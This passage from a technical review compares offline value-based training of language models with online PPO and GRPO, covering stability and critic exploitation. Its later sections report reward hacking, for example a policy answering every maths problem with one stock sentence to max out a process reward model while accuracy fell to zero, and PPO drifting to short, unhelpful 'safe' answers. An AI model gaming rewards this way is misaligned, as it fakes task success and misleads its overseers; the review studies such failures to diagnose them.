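Observed returns seem a sensible first choice for the support log. They are simpler, and the clearest advantage of bootstrapping came on tasks that Abdulhai and colleagues designed to require stitching. Support chats, by contrast, repeat even less than positions in the endgame log, 93 per cent of which are unique.

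### Fixed data against fresh samples

On these tasks, offline values often matched or beat this version of PPO. ILQL beat PPO in six of the ten settings, and the observed-return method beat PPO in five. PPO beat ILQL in the other four, by 32 points in the endgames and by 1 to 4 points in the rest.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that PPO lost in Maze and Wordle because its training was unstable and it needed more samples than it was allowed. In some runs, mainly in the maze, performance rose and then collapsed. The effect of the sample limit is harder to judge. If a sample means a whole game, PPO could play up to 80 times as many maze games as the log contains, and it still lost. In Wordle, ILQL learned from at least ten times as many games as PPO. In the endgames and the two guessing games, the numbers could be about equal, but PPO won in the endgames and lost in both guessing games, so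 the number of games alone does not explain the results.

An imitation loss in PPO's training may also explain the Wordle result. Only Wordle used this loss, which had a weight of 10 and pulled the policy back towards a player who mostly guesses at random. Plain imitation scored 79.9, and PPO improved on it by only 4 points. Longer PPO runs, repeated with different random seeds and with a smaller weight on the imitation loss, could distinguish between the explanations.

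Comparing ILQL with PPO changes both the data and the learning rule, so it cannot isolate the effect of fresh samples. A few other runs in the benchmark change mainly the data. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained PPO on the fixed endgame log, it won 28 per cent of the test positions, little better than plain imitation at 26 per cent. Online PPO won 88 per cent. In full chess games, PPO's return was −20.9 with fixed data and −16.0 with fresh games. These results show that PPO needs fresh samples, as expected from its derivation, which assumes them.

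Filtered imitation can train on either offline data or fresh samples. Fresh samples improved it in six settings, for example from 79.1 to 95.2 in Wordle, but made it worse in the maze with the position given and in all three conversation tasks. In Twenty Questions, online filtered imitation scored 55.2, below the 57.1 of plain imitation. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the method's weakness to a lack of exploration. Another likely reason is that the online runs in the conversation tasks were too short.

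Better data might explain PPO's success in the endgames, since a strong player generates good games. To check this, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the behaviour model to imitate the games that PPO had played. At best, the imitating model won 41 per cent of positions, compared with PPO's 88 per cent. This is puzzling because a good copy of a strong player should win nearly as often. By the published settings, the last ten rounds of play contained only about 5,000 games, which may have been too few to copy from. Nobody trained ILQL or the observed-return method on PPO's games, although that would have tested more directly whether offline values can make equally good use of good data.

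These models were small even by 2023 standards. GPT-4, given a few examples in its prompt and no further training, scored 95.7 in Twenty Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, higher than every trained model. But it scored 0 in both chess tasks.

### Trajectory Bellman residual minimization

LMRL-Gym compares a value method trained on fixed data with a policy-gradient method trained on fresh data. A value method could also be trained on fresh data. *QLASS* (2025) argues against online Q-learning for language agents because random exploration among all possible texts would almost never find a reward. But a pretrained model already writes plausible text, so it does not have to explore at random.

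Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, train a model in this way. Their method, TBRM, treats the model's logits as Q-values, as ShiQ does, and needs no separate critic. For a prompt x and a response with reward R, it minimises a single squared error:

[V(x) + η Σ_t ℓ_t − R]²

Here ℓ_t is the same log-ratio as in OREO's losses, and V(x) is ShiQ's value for the prompt without the reference model's term subtracted. TBRM has one error for the whole response, rather than one per token as in OREO. In the gradient of TBRM's loss, the log-probability of every token gets the same weight, proportional to R − V(x) − η Σ_t ℓ_t. So although the logits represent token values, each update gives the tokens equal credit, much as a response-level method does.

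Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can use fixed data and still approach the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, if the model can represent the solution and the data cover the relevant states well enough. In their analysis, the effect of a mismatch between the data and the policy depends on individual states rather than whole trajectories, which they present as a way to avoid exponential growth with length. This helps with a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes, but it helps little with text, where the state contains every earlier token. The mismatch at the last token is then the importance ratio of the whole response, which can still grow exponentially.

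In the experiments, however, the data were freshly sampled. At each step the current model wrote new solutions to a batch of mathematics problems and trained on those. Yuan and colleagues used about 17,400 problems and two Qwen2.5-Math models, and tested the results on six sets of problems. The unweighted averages over the six were:

| Method | Responses per problem | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
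|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM beat both PPO and GRPO by about one percentage point, though the order changes on some tests. On the 2024 AIME competition, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.4 per cent with PPO and 24.1 per cent with single-response TBRM. With one response per problem, TBRM used a third less memory than PPO and took 22.5 per cent less time.

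The experiments therefore support using a value-based loss in place of PPO's, at least for mathematics solutions of up to 2,048 tokens. They do not test whether this loss would work on a fixed log.

### Comparisons on newer models

No like-for-like comparison of offline token values with PPO or GRPO exists for a current model. Such a test would train one copy of a model on a fixed log with a method such as ILQL or OREO, train another copy on fresh samples with PPO or GRPO, and evaluate both on the same tasks.

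One reason direct comparisons are rare is that researchers tend to compare their methods with others of the same kind, offline or online. Zhen and colleagues trained agents offline with ILQL's expectile loss and compared them with prompting, a DPO-based method and another offline hierarchical method, among others, but not with PPO or GRPO. *VETTA* (October 2026), a paper on credit assignment for agents, uses only online methods as its reinforcement-learning baselines: PPO, GRPO and four related methods. Both papers include tests on ScienceWorld. Cost also discourages direct comparison. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* calls online training prohibitively expensive for language models.

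*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest to making this comparison for agents. It compares Retrospex, an offline reinforcement-learning method, with GRPO and its extension GiGPO on the WebShop shopping task, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But the researchers ran only Retrospex and took the GRPO and GiGPO scores from the paper that introduced GiGPO, so differences in the training set-up could affect the ranking.

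A*-PO is a hybrid method that estimates the best achievable values offline, then trains the policy online on one fresh response per prompt. According to the review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), A*-PO matches or beats PPO and GRPO while taking as little as half the time and using over 30 per cent less memory. It still needs fresh responses, so it would not help a company that has only logged data.

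Several groups have trained models for mathematics on older or fixed data without learning token values. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 85.7 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. They had it answer 6,068 hard problems eight times each, kept 30,215 of the answers, and trained it to make the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Its score rose to 90.9 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 84.2 to 85.6 per cent on the 2025 problems. They claim the method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they support this only with general arguments and report no GRPO run from the same starting model. They also acknowledge that a fixed set of answers limits how far a model can improve, and recommend the method mainly for models that are already strong.

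Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, give a better measure of how fresh the samples must be. They divided training into a few long stages, for example four, and at the start of each they generated a large set of responses to train on. Across five models, this matched or beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics and took about half the time. To keep training stable, they had to loosen the clipping and drop part of the update from some failed responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) had used GRPO only with fresh samples, because the proof that justifies older samples for PPO does not carry over to advantages for whole responses.

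This partly answers the earlier question of how often a developer needs new data. For mathematics problems with automatic marking, a few rounds can be enough. The support company's case is harder because its first log comes from people rather than the model in training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) likewise reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on competition mathematics and programming while reusing older samples. It leaves learning values from such data and adding data written by people to future work.

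## Is offline training more stable than online PPO?

Besides cost, the usual argument for offline training is stability. The word covers at least four different properties:

- Runs that differ only in their random seed end with similar scores.
- Scores change little when the developer changes a setting such as the learning rate.
- Within a run, the score rises or levels off and does not fall back.
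- The model keeps writing usable text, without shrinking its answers or repeating itself.

A method can have one of these properties and lack another, and most experiments measure only one or two. Offline training has often looked more stable than PPO, but it can also collapse, and its advantage has appeared mainly against versions of PPO that had little tuning or a critic flaw that researchers have since fixed.

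### The Helpful and Harmless experiment

Baheti and colleagues compared 12 methods, including PPO, in their main test of A-LoL, which imitates only responses that score above the reference model's average. All 12 started from the same LLaMA-7B model, already fine-tuned on Helpful and Harmless, the assistant conversations described earlier. The training set had 143,000 conversations. They ran each method with three random seeds.

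A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the rewards for training. A larger one, with about 6.5 billion parameters, scored the final test, so that a method could not win only because it suited the smaller model. About a quarter of the 8,200 test prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, and the rest ask for help or advice.

DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, and PRO extends it to rankings and adds an imitation loss. In the table, ± shows the spread over the three seeds, and the last column shows the share of the answers' three-word sequences that are distinct.

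| Method | Test reward | Tokens per answer | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51 | 40% |
| Plain imitation | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43 | 55% |
| PRO | 54.1 ± 0.6 | 43 | 56% |
| DPO without reference model | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 91 | 43% |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 67 | 50% |
| Reward-weighted imitation | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 43 | 62% |
| GOLD with response rewards | 54.5 ± 0.3 | 44 | 58% |
| R-LoL | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 39 | 64% |
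| A-LoL (ref. free) | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 41 | 65% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42 | 66% |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40 | 73% |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44 | 64% |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 17 | 55% |

PPO had the smallest spread across seeds, so by that measure it was the most stable method. But it reliably learned to give short, safe answers that were not much use. Its answers were a third as long as the reference model's, and it scored below plain imitation. On the prompts meant to provoke harm, it did about as well as A-LoL (64.0 against 64.3). On the requests for help, it averaged about 42, compared with 41 for the reference model and 55 for A-LoL.

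With only three seeds, the differences in spread are uncertain. A-LoL's spread is 0.3 and DPO's is 0.8, but if these figures are standard deviations and the two methods were equally variable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The scores on validation prompts during training are better evidence. DPO's runs varied more than those of plain imitation, while A-LoL's were about as consistent as those of the methods that use rewards directly. DPO is also an offline method, so training on fixed data does not by itself make runs consistent.

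DPO had the highest reward, but neither GPT-4 nor human annotators ranked it first. Baheti and colleagues asked both to compare the best models' answers with the preferred responses in the original data. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. On helpfulness, GPT-4 chose A-LoL's answer over the dataset's response in 53.8 per cent of pairs, and DPO's in 41.2 per cent. The human figures were 53.5 and 47.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with about 130 pairs for each method.

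On safety, A-LoL sequence won most often, at 73.2 per cent with GPT-4 as judge and 63.3 per cent with human judges. DPO won 60.2 per cent with GPT-4 and 53.5 per cent with humans. The human safety figures come from fewer than 50 pairs per method. Neither the GPT-4 nor the human comparison included PPO, so the evidence against its answers comes from their length and the reward model's scores.

### Did PPO get a fair test?

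PPO ran for about 2.6 times as many training steps as the offline methods and took roughly six days, almost six times as long. Baheti and colleagues tried four learning rates for PPO, from 0.0000005 to 0.0002. They also tried collecting 128 responses per update instead of 16, but the results were worse. PPO's validation reward rose for about 2,000 steps and then hardly changed for the remaining 4,000.

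Still, this was probably a weak PPO run. The researchers chose PPO's settings on a single seed. More importantly, the offline methods trained on responses from a much larger model, while PPO learned only from its own attempts. Imitating the larger model's responses alone raised the reward from 44.7 to 51.9. Starting PPO from the resulting model would have been a fairer test of whether fresh samples add anything. Baheti and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a good starting policy and a well-calibrated reward model.

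They also scored an outside model with 6 billion parameters, trained with PPO on the same data by other developers. It did even worse, with a reward of 37.1 and answers of 13 tokens, so short answers were not limited to one team's runs. But PPO slightly outscored DPO on all five datasets in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, so scoring below plain imitation is not typical of PPO.

### Sensitivity to settings

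The main evidence on how much ILQL's scores depend on its settings comes from the picture game with a penalty for yes-or-no answers. Snell and colleagues ran each offline method with several settings and calculated the standard deviation of the scores.

| Method | Best score | Spread across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Single-step values | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
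| Conservative Q-learning | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered imitation | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| ψ-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |

The conservative Q-learning variant trains Q towards the highest value in the whole vocabulary. A decision transformer learns to imitate the log with each record's return as an extra input, and the developer then sets that input to a high return when the model generates text. ψ-learning is an older method that uses a language model's probabilities while learning values.

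ILQL had the best score and a small spread across settings. ψ-learning's scores varied only slightly more but were poor at every setting. These spreads also depend on which settings the researchers tried, since a wider range of values tends to produce a wider range of scores.

This test did not include PPO, so it is not evidence that ILQL is easier to tune than PPO. The offline methods differed widely. Weighted training on ILQL's values, which uses noisy exponential weights, varied the most. A-LoL needs clipping but not a precise clipping range, since narrowing the range from ε = 0.9 to 0.2 made the results only slightly worse.

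### The same weights on fresh samples

A-LoL differs from PPO in both its loss and the source of its data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept the data online and changed the loss. It compared PPO with advantage-weighted regression (the exponentially weighted imitation of Peng and colleagues) and with a new method, APA.

Using weighted regression online is a problem because its target moves every round. Each round imitates samples from the latest policy, so it multiplies that policy by exp(A/η) again. If a token keeps an advantage of 0.1 and η = 1, one round multiplies its relative probability by 1.105, and 50 rounds multiply it by 148. In practice the advantage would shrink as the policy improved, but the target would still move. With a fixed log, the target stays the same because the data always come from the same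 behaviour model.

APA ties every round to the initial model instead. It minimises

[log πθ(a|s) − log π_init(a|s) − A(s,a)/η]²

so a token with an advantage of 0.1 should end up 1.105 times as likely as in the initial model, however many rounds there are. (Zhu and colleagues write λ for η.) The formula omits the normalising term Z(s), on the argument that Z is close to 1 when advantages are small compared with η. In the earlier example with three opening words, Z is 1.04 at η = 0.5 but 3.04 at η = 0.1. No policy can match a target whose probabilities add up to 3.04, so the proof that APA reaches the ideal policy really applies only where Z equals 1.

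Zhu and colleagues first tested the three methods on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, using Pythia models and three seeds. At 125 million and 1 billion parameters, PPO's reward rose and then fell, while weighted regression and APA remained stable. PPO was more stable at 6 billion parameters. However, the batch size decreased from 8 to 1 as the models grew, so model size may not explain the difference.

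With LLaMA-7B on StackExchange questions, weighted regression was the unstable method, showing some instability at every setting the researchers tried. APA reached a higher reward than either of the other two methods. Weighted regression was also more sensitive to η. Its loss exploded at η = 0.1, the value used for APA, so the researchers raised η to 1. This change lowers the weight for an advantage of 1 from about 22,000 to 2.7.

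These results suggest that fresh samples are not the whole cause of PPO's instability, because APA used fresh samples too. Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability to PPO's KL controller, which adjusts the penalty for leaving the initial model as training proceeds. Without the penalty, PPO learned about as quickly as APA but moved further from the initial model. They ran PPO with a software library's default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

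The methods ranked differently on fixed data. APA's performance dropped substantially, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to situations missing from the log. APA's loss may also contribute, because it can lower the probability of a bad recorded token without controlling which unrecorded tokens become more likely. Weighted regression only trains the model towards recorded tokens. It usually beat ILQL offline, which is evidence against Snell and colleagues' preference for applying values at decoding. However, both methods did poorly with larger models.

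### Why PPO's critic fails in long reasoning

PPO fails most dramatically when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the solutions became much shorter. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer and gave no bonus for short solutions, so the researchers looked for the cause in the critic.

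Yuan and colleagues found two faults. The first comes from the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones, and its score tends to rise as a response nears its end. PPO credits tokens for these increases. If the critic's score rises by 0.001 per token solely because of position, then with λ = 0.95 this adds about 0.02 to the advantage of a token with 100 steps to go, but only 0.005 to that of a token with five steps to go. Training therefore favours early tokens, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, makes responses shorter.

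The other fault is that the critic learns the value of early text almost entirely from its own predictions for later text, because setting λ to 0.95, as in DQO, leaves the final reward almost no weight in the early targets.

Both repairs resemble offline value learning. The first trains the critic before policy training begins, using responses sampled from the frozen policy and the rewards they earned. The second keeps training the critic on observed returns (λ = 1) during policy training, while the policy's advantages still use λ = 0.95 or a little more. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the repairs raised accuracy on AIME problems from 5.6 to 41.9 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for GRPO, which has no critic. With 16,000 tokens, the repaired version scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 38.9 per cent.

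The repaired method is still sensitive to its settings. With the critic at λ = 1, changing only the policy's λ gave these results:

| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.00 | 29.4 |

Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was prepared. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of preparation, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest preparation overfitted the critic.

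*VAPO* (2025), by the same ByteDance research group, replaces the fixed λ for the policy with one that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. If α is 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the weight of later forecast changes halves over about 3.5 per cent of the response, so a long solution no longer loses sight of its outcome faster, relative to its length, than a short one.

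The method also averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. Averaging within each response first would give tokens in long responses less influence, leaving faults in those responses uncorrected. The method allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, which keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it adds an imitation loss on correct solutions.

With all these changes, a Qwen model of the same size scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 after 5,000 steps, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. It also beat DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, by about 10 points. *VAPO* reports similar results across several runs, none of which crashed. These results are good evidence that online PPO can be stable in several senses at once, at least where a program can check the answers. But this stability takes a good deal of engineering, and the unstable PPO runs in LMRL-Gym had none of these changes.

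Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, removes these faults but creates other problems. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that training must wait for the slowest response in each group. In systems that generate and train at the same time, this delay makes more of the samples come from an outdated policy.

### How offline runs deteriorate

A safeguard can destabilise offline training, as happened with A-LoL KL. Its test reward was the highest of the A-LoL variants, with a spread of only 0.3, but its validation reward fell towards the end of training. The test figures don't reflect this drop because Baheti and colleagues tested the best saved version from each run, not the last.

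They attribute the drop to the KL penalty taking over from the rest of the loss, and the formula makes this easy to see. For each recorded response, A-LoL KL raises

A log πθ(y|x) − β log [πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)]

Because the reference model never changes, the gradient is (A − β) ∇log πθ(y|x). A response with an advantage smaller than β therefore has a negative weight, even though A-LoL kept it as a good example. Training lowers its probability, and nothing in the formula limits how far it can fall. A true KL penalty, averaged over the policy's own outputs, would pull the policy back towards the reference model, but a penalty calculated only on recorded responses can push the policy away from those responses.

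*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* examines a related problem in methods that raise the probability of correct solutions and lower that of wrong ones. Correct and wrong solutions share many steps, so the two kinds of update work against each other. This conflict was much stronger on mathematics than on film reviews or the assistant conversations in Helpful and Harmless. A method that trains steadily on assistant conversations may therefore fail on mathematics.

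The paper's baseline uses the remedy described earlier, weighting each update by the solution's current probability. In a long run, this weighting reduced the updates too late. The probabilities of correct and wrong solutions fell together, and accuracy dropped clearly at around 14,000 steps.

Future Policy Approximation (FPA) brakes earlier by using an estimate of where the policy is heading:

π̂ ∝ πθ^(1+k) / πref^k

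where k sets how far ahead to look. (The paper writes λ for k.) Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the one from a wrong solution has fallen from a probability of 0.5 to 0.4. With k = 2, its estimated future probability is 0.23, so its update already has a little over half the weight that the current probability would give it. The estimate can be good. A policy extrapolated from step 5,000 had a KL divergence of 0.67 from the actual policy at step 20,000, compared with 12.69 without extrapolation.

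FPA stayed fairly steady where the baseline collapsed. In shorter runs on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems was:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 |
| Baseline with a lower learning rate | 42.7 |
| Baseline with half the penalty for wrong solutions | 45.1 |
| Baseline | 46.3 |
| Baseline with a KL penalty | 48.4 |
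| FPA for wrong solutions only | 47.9 |
| FPA | 51.8 |
| FPA for correct solutions only | 18.6 |

Smaller steps and milder penalties did not help, so when FPA reduces updates seems to matter more than how much it reduces them on average. Using FPA only for correct solutions caused a collapse. The probabilities of these solutions were already falling, and because FPA forecast a further fall, it reduced the updates that could have reversed the decline. Full FPA beat the baseline at every value of k from 0.5 to 10, and it kept the best average in a repeat of the main experiment with three seeds. The gain was much smaller on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, from 29.7 to 30.9 per cent.

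The paper also compares FPA with DAPO, an online method. On two data-centre GPUs, FPA reached 73 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data, while DAPO needed about 17 hours. This is a strong argument that FPA saves time, particularly as a developer can reuse the same data to try other settings. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the comparison tracks accuracy over time and does not measure how often either kind of training fails.

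## Can the policy exploit errors in the critic?

A policy that follows a critic favours text the critic rates highly, including text it overrates. In the support log, for example, "Glad that's sorted!" appears mostly in successful chats, because experts write it after fixing the problem. If the critic assigns a high value to the phrase itself, the model may learn to write it before fixing anything.

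Such mistakes can come from three places. The reward may be wrong. For instance, if the company marks a chat as solved whenever the customer stops writing, replies that make people give up score 1. The learned values may be wrong even when the rewards are right, because the log has few similar chats or because bootstrapping copied an error from later tokens. The critic may also be wrong about text unlike anything in the log, because no score has corrected its estimates there. Training on fixed data limits the harm from errors about unfamiliar text, but not from errors in the reward.

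*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a change to the policy that raises the observed reward but lowers the intended one. By analogy, a policy exploits its critic when a change raises the critic's prediction but not the training reward. Distinguishing the two requires the critic's prediction, the training reward and an independent judgement for the same replies. The policy is exploiting the critic if only the prediction rises, and hacking the reward if the training reward also rises while the independent judgement falls.

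### Where errors enter each method

During ILQL training, only overestimates for recorded tokens can enter the targets. Decoding is more exposed to the critic's errors because it uses the critic's values for every token in the vocabulary. Snell and colleagues noted that a fine-tuned behaviour model gives some probability even to extremely unlikely tokens, and that the critic's values for those tokens may be wrong. This does harm even if the values are too low as often as too high. Suppose the behaviour model spreads 1 per cent of its probability over thousands of tokens that never follow a certain text, and the critic's errors on them are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. At η = 0.125, an underrated token can lose only the little probability it had, while an overrated one can gain many times that amount. The total probability of these tokens rises from 1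 to about 7 per cent.

Weighted training gives no weight to a token that never occurs in the data, however much the critic overrates it. This protection covers single tokens but not whole replies, because the model can combine patterns from the data into a reply that nobody wrote. A phrase boosted in one kind of chat may also spread to others, since the same parameters are used for all of them. Methods with negative weights, such as OREO, are less protected, because the probability they take from a bad token in the data can go to tokens absent from it.

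In A-LoL, the policy has little room to exploit errors in the critic, because the critic predicts only the average reward for a prompt. An error in that average can make training keep a poor response or drop a good one, but it cannot change how responses to the same prompt rank against each other. Errors in the reward itself carry over in full to each response's estimated advantage.

PPO searches for high-scoring text, so it is more likely to find a critic's mistakes. But it also gets new rewards for that text, which correct the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues note that with full observed returns, a wrong critic adds noise but no bias. When the reward model itself is wrong, PPO can find and reinforce a faulty kind of reply that no log contains.

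### How far one overrated token can rise

Suppose a token has a probability of 1 per cent in the data and is no better than the alternatives, but the critic overrates it by 0.5. Its weight is exp(0.5/η), while the other tokens have a weight of 1. At η = 1, its weight is 1.65 and its new probability is 0.0165 / (0.0165 + 0.99), or 1.6 per cent. At η = 0.125, its weight is 54.6 and its new probability is 35.5 per cent.

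The model can make this mistake at many positions in a reply. The last column of the table gives the probability that it chooses at least one such overrated token if ten positions each have one.

| Setting | Weight | Probability of the token | At least one in ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 | 1.0% | 10% |
| η = 1 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 15% |
| η = 0.125 | 54.6 | 35.5% | 99% |
| η = 0.125, weights capped at 20 | 20 | 16.8% | 84% |

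The calculation treats the ten choices as independent, which probably makes the critic look more reliable than it is. Once the reply contains a bad token, it is less like anything in the log, so the critic's estimate for the next token is based on less relevant data.

Errors can also build up while the critic is learning. Suppose two equally common tokens have the same true value, and the estimate for each is 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. If ILQL had only one Q head, V at τ = 0.7 would be 0.01 too high on average, because the expectile gives more weight to the higher estimate. Bootstrapping carries this excess back to the previous token, where the expectile adds another 0.01. After 100 tokens, with a discount of 0.99, the overestimate would be 0.63, on a scale where success is worth 1.

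The critic overestimates continuations more when they are harder to predict, so the policy drifts towards text where the critic is least reliable. An equal overestimate for every option would cancel out. Training on observed returns avoids this build-up of overestimates.

### Perfect scores on Reddit

Snell and colleagues' Reddit experiments show that exploitation is hard to recognise from scores. They trained models on 4 million comments to reply to a post or comment. One task used OpenAI's toxicity filter to assign a reward of 0 to a harmless reply, −5 to a moderately toxic one and −10 to a toxic one. The other assigned 10 to a reply whose votes were positive and 0 otherwise.

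Nobody could vote on newly generated replies, so the researchers trained a classifier on a separate part of the data to predict the votes, and used it to grade all the models on the voting task. They also trained a version on the classifier's predictions instead of the real votes.

| Method | Toxicity | Votes, trained on real votes | Votes, trained on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |
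| Single-step method | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| Filtered imitation | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Plain imitation | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

The 10.0 in the last column does not rule out exploitation, because the same classifier supplied the training rewards and graded the result. If it overrates "Thank you", the critic learns to predict the inflated rewards, the policy learns to write "Thank you", and the classifier gives that reply 10, the same score as a reply that readers would vote for. The classifier also gave full marks to any reply with at least a 50 per cent predicted chance of positive votes, so the average could be perfect even if every prediction was close to 50 per cent.

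Other results in the paper give reason for suspicion. The toxicity filter gave the two ILQL models trained for votes an average of exactly −5.00, with a reported margin of 0.00, so it apparently rated every reply as moderately toxic. Plain imitation did better, at −3.51. The vote-trained models' replies had an entropy of about 0.2, compared with 128 for plain imitation, so these models almost always gave the same reply to a given comment. Together, these figures suggest that they gave much the same reply to every comment.

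Snell and colleagues also compared the replies with human-written ones. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, plain imitation scored 7 and ILQL trained on the classifier scored 0.31 at its highest β. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. These measures are weak evidence on their own because a good reply need not resemble the recorded one.

In the toxicity task, Snell and colleagues checked the filter against human judgment by asking 41 people 48 questions each about the models' comments. Raters called ILQL's comments at β = 32 toxic in none of 164 ratings, compared with 12 of 158 for filtered imitation. So ILQL did not simply learn to write toxic comments that the filter missed. But the reward covered only toxicity, and ILQL's ROUGE-L fell to 0.35 at this setting. The single-step method at β = 32 had a perfect toxicity score and exactly zero on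 both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, the same scores an empty reply would get.

Snell and colleagues could not do the same check for votes because they found that people could not reliably judge whether a comment would be popular, especially without its context. Many of the comments were short phrases like "Yes". They therefore treated the classifier as the closest thing they had to ground truth.

The closest thing to direct evidence of critic exploitation comes from the single-step method trained on real votes. As β increased, giving the critic more influence, the replies' score fell from 6.23 at β = 1 to 4.66 at β = 2 and 0.09 at β = 8 and above. The classifier that scored them had no part in that training. However, entropy was zero by β = 8, so the score may depend on one repeated reply, which the classifier could have misjudged. ILQL differed only in using τ = 0.6 instead of 0.5, yet its score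 rose to 9.83 as β increased.

A further test shows that a critic can tolerate random errors in the reward. Snell and colleagues relabelled the moderately toxic comments at random as either harmless or highly toxic. Filtered imitation's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61 because it now imitated comments wrongly marked as harmless. ILQL still scored 0.0 because a critic averages over similar comments, so random errors largely cancel. Systematic errors, such as a filter always missing one kind of insult, do not cancel.

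### What happens when models optimise a faulty score

Research on reward models has measured this kind of failure more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against one reward model and graded them with another, a "gold" model that stood in for the true goal. It found formulas that predict the gold score from the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Past a certain divergence, further optimisation lowers the gold score, which is called over-optimisation.

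Over-optimisation occurred with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. At a given divergence from the initial policy, best-of-n was further along than reinforcement learning in both improvement and over-optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by similar amounts. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so keeping values out of training does not prevent over-optimisation. Systems such as CHAI, in which a critic ranks drafts, select text in much the same way.

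Training on fixed data can also lead to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, which can all learn from a fixed set of preferences without a separate reward model. It found consistent over-optimisation in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at several limits on the KL divergence. But these methods also lower the probability of rejected responses, and some of that probability can move to text outside the dataset. Imitation with positive weights does not push probability away from recorded text in this way, so the result does not show how much weighted training would over-optimise.

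### Policies that game step values

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, provide evidence closer to token values. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of these models. Skywork's models estimate the probability of success after each step, so they are effectively state-value critics. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

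In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

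Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork's model was rewarding by having solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but rewording the trained model's solutions lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43 per cent of the gain to style. The other 57 per cent may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy hardly improved. The problems were far too hard for such a small model, so the experiment does not show how much exploitation would occur on problems the model could learn to solve.

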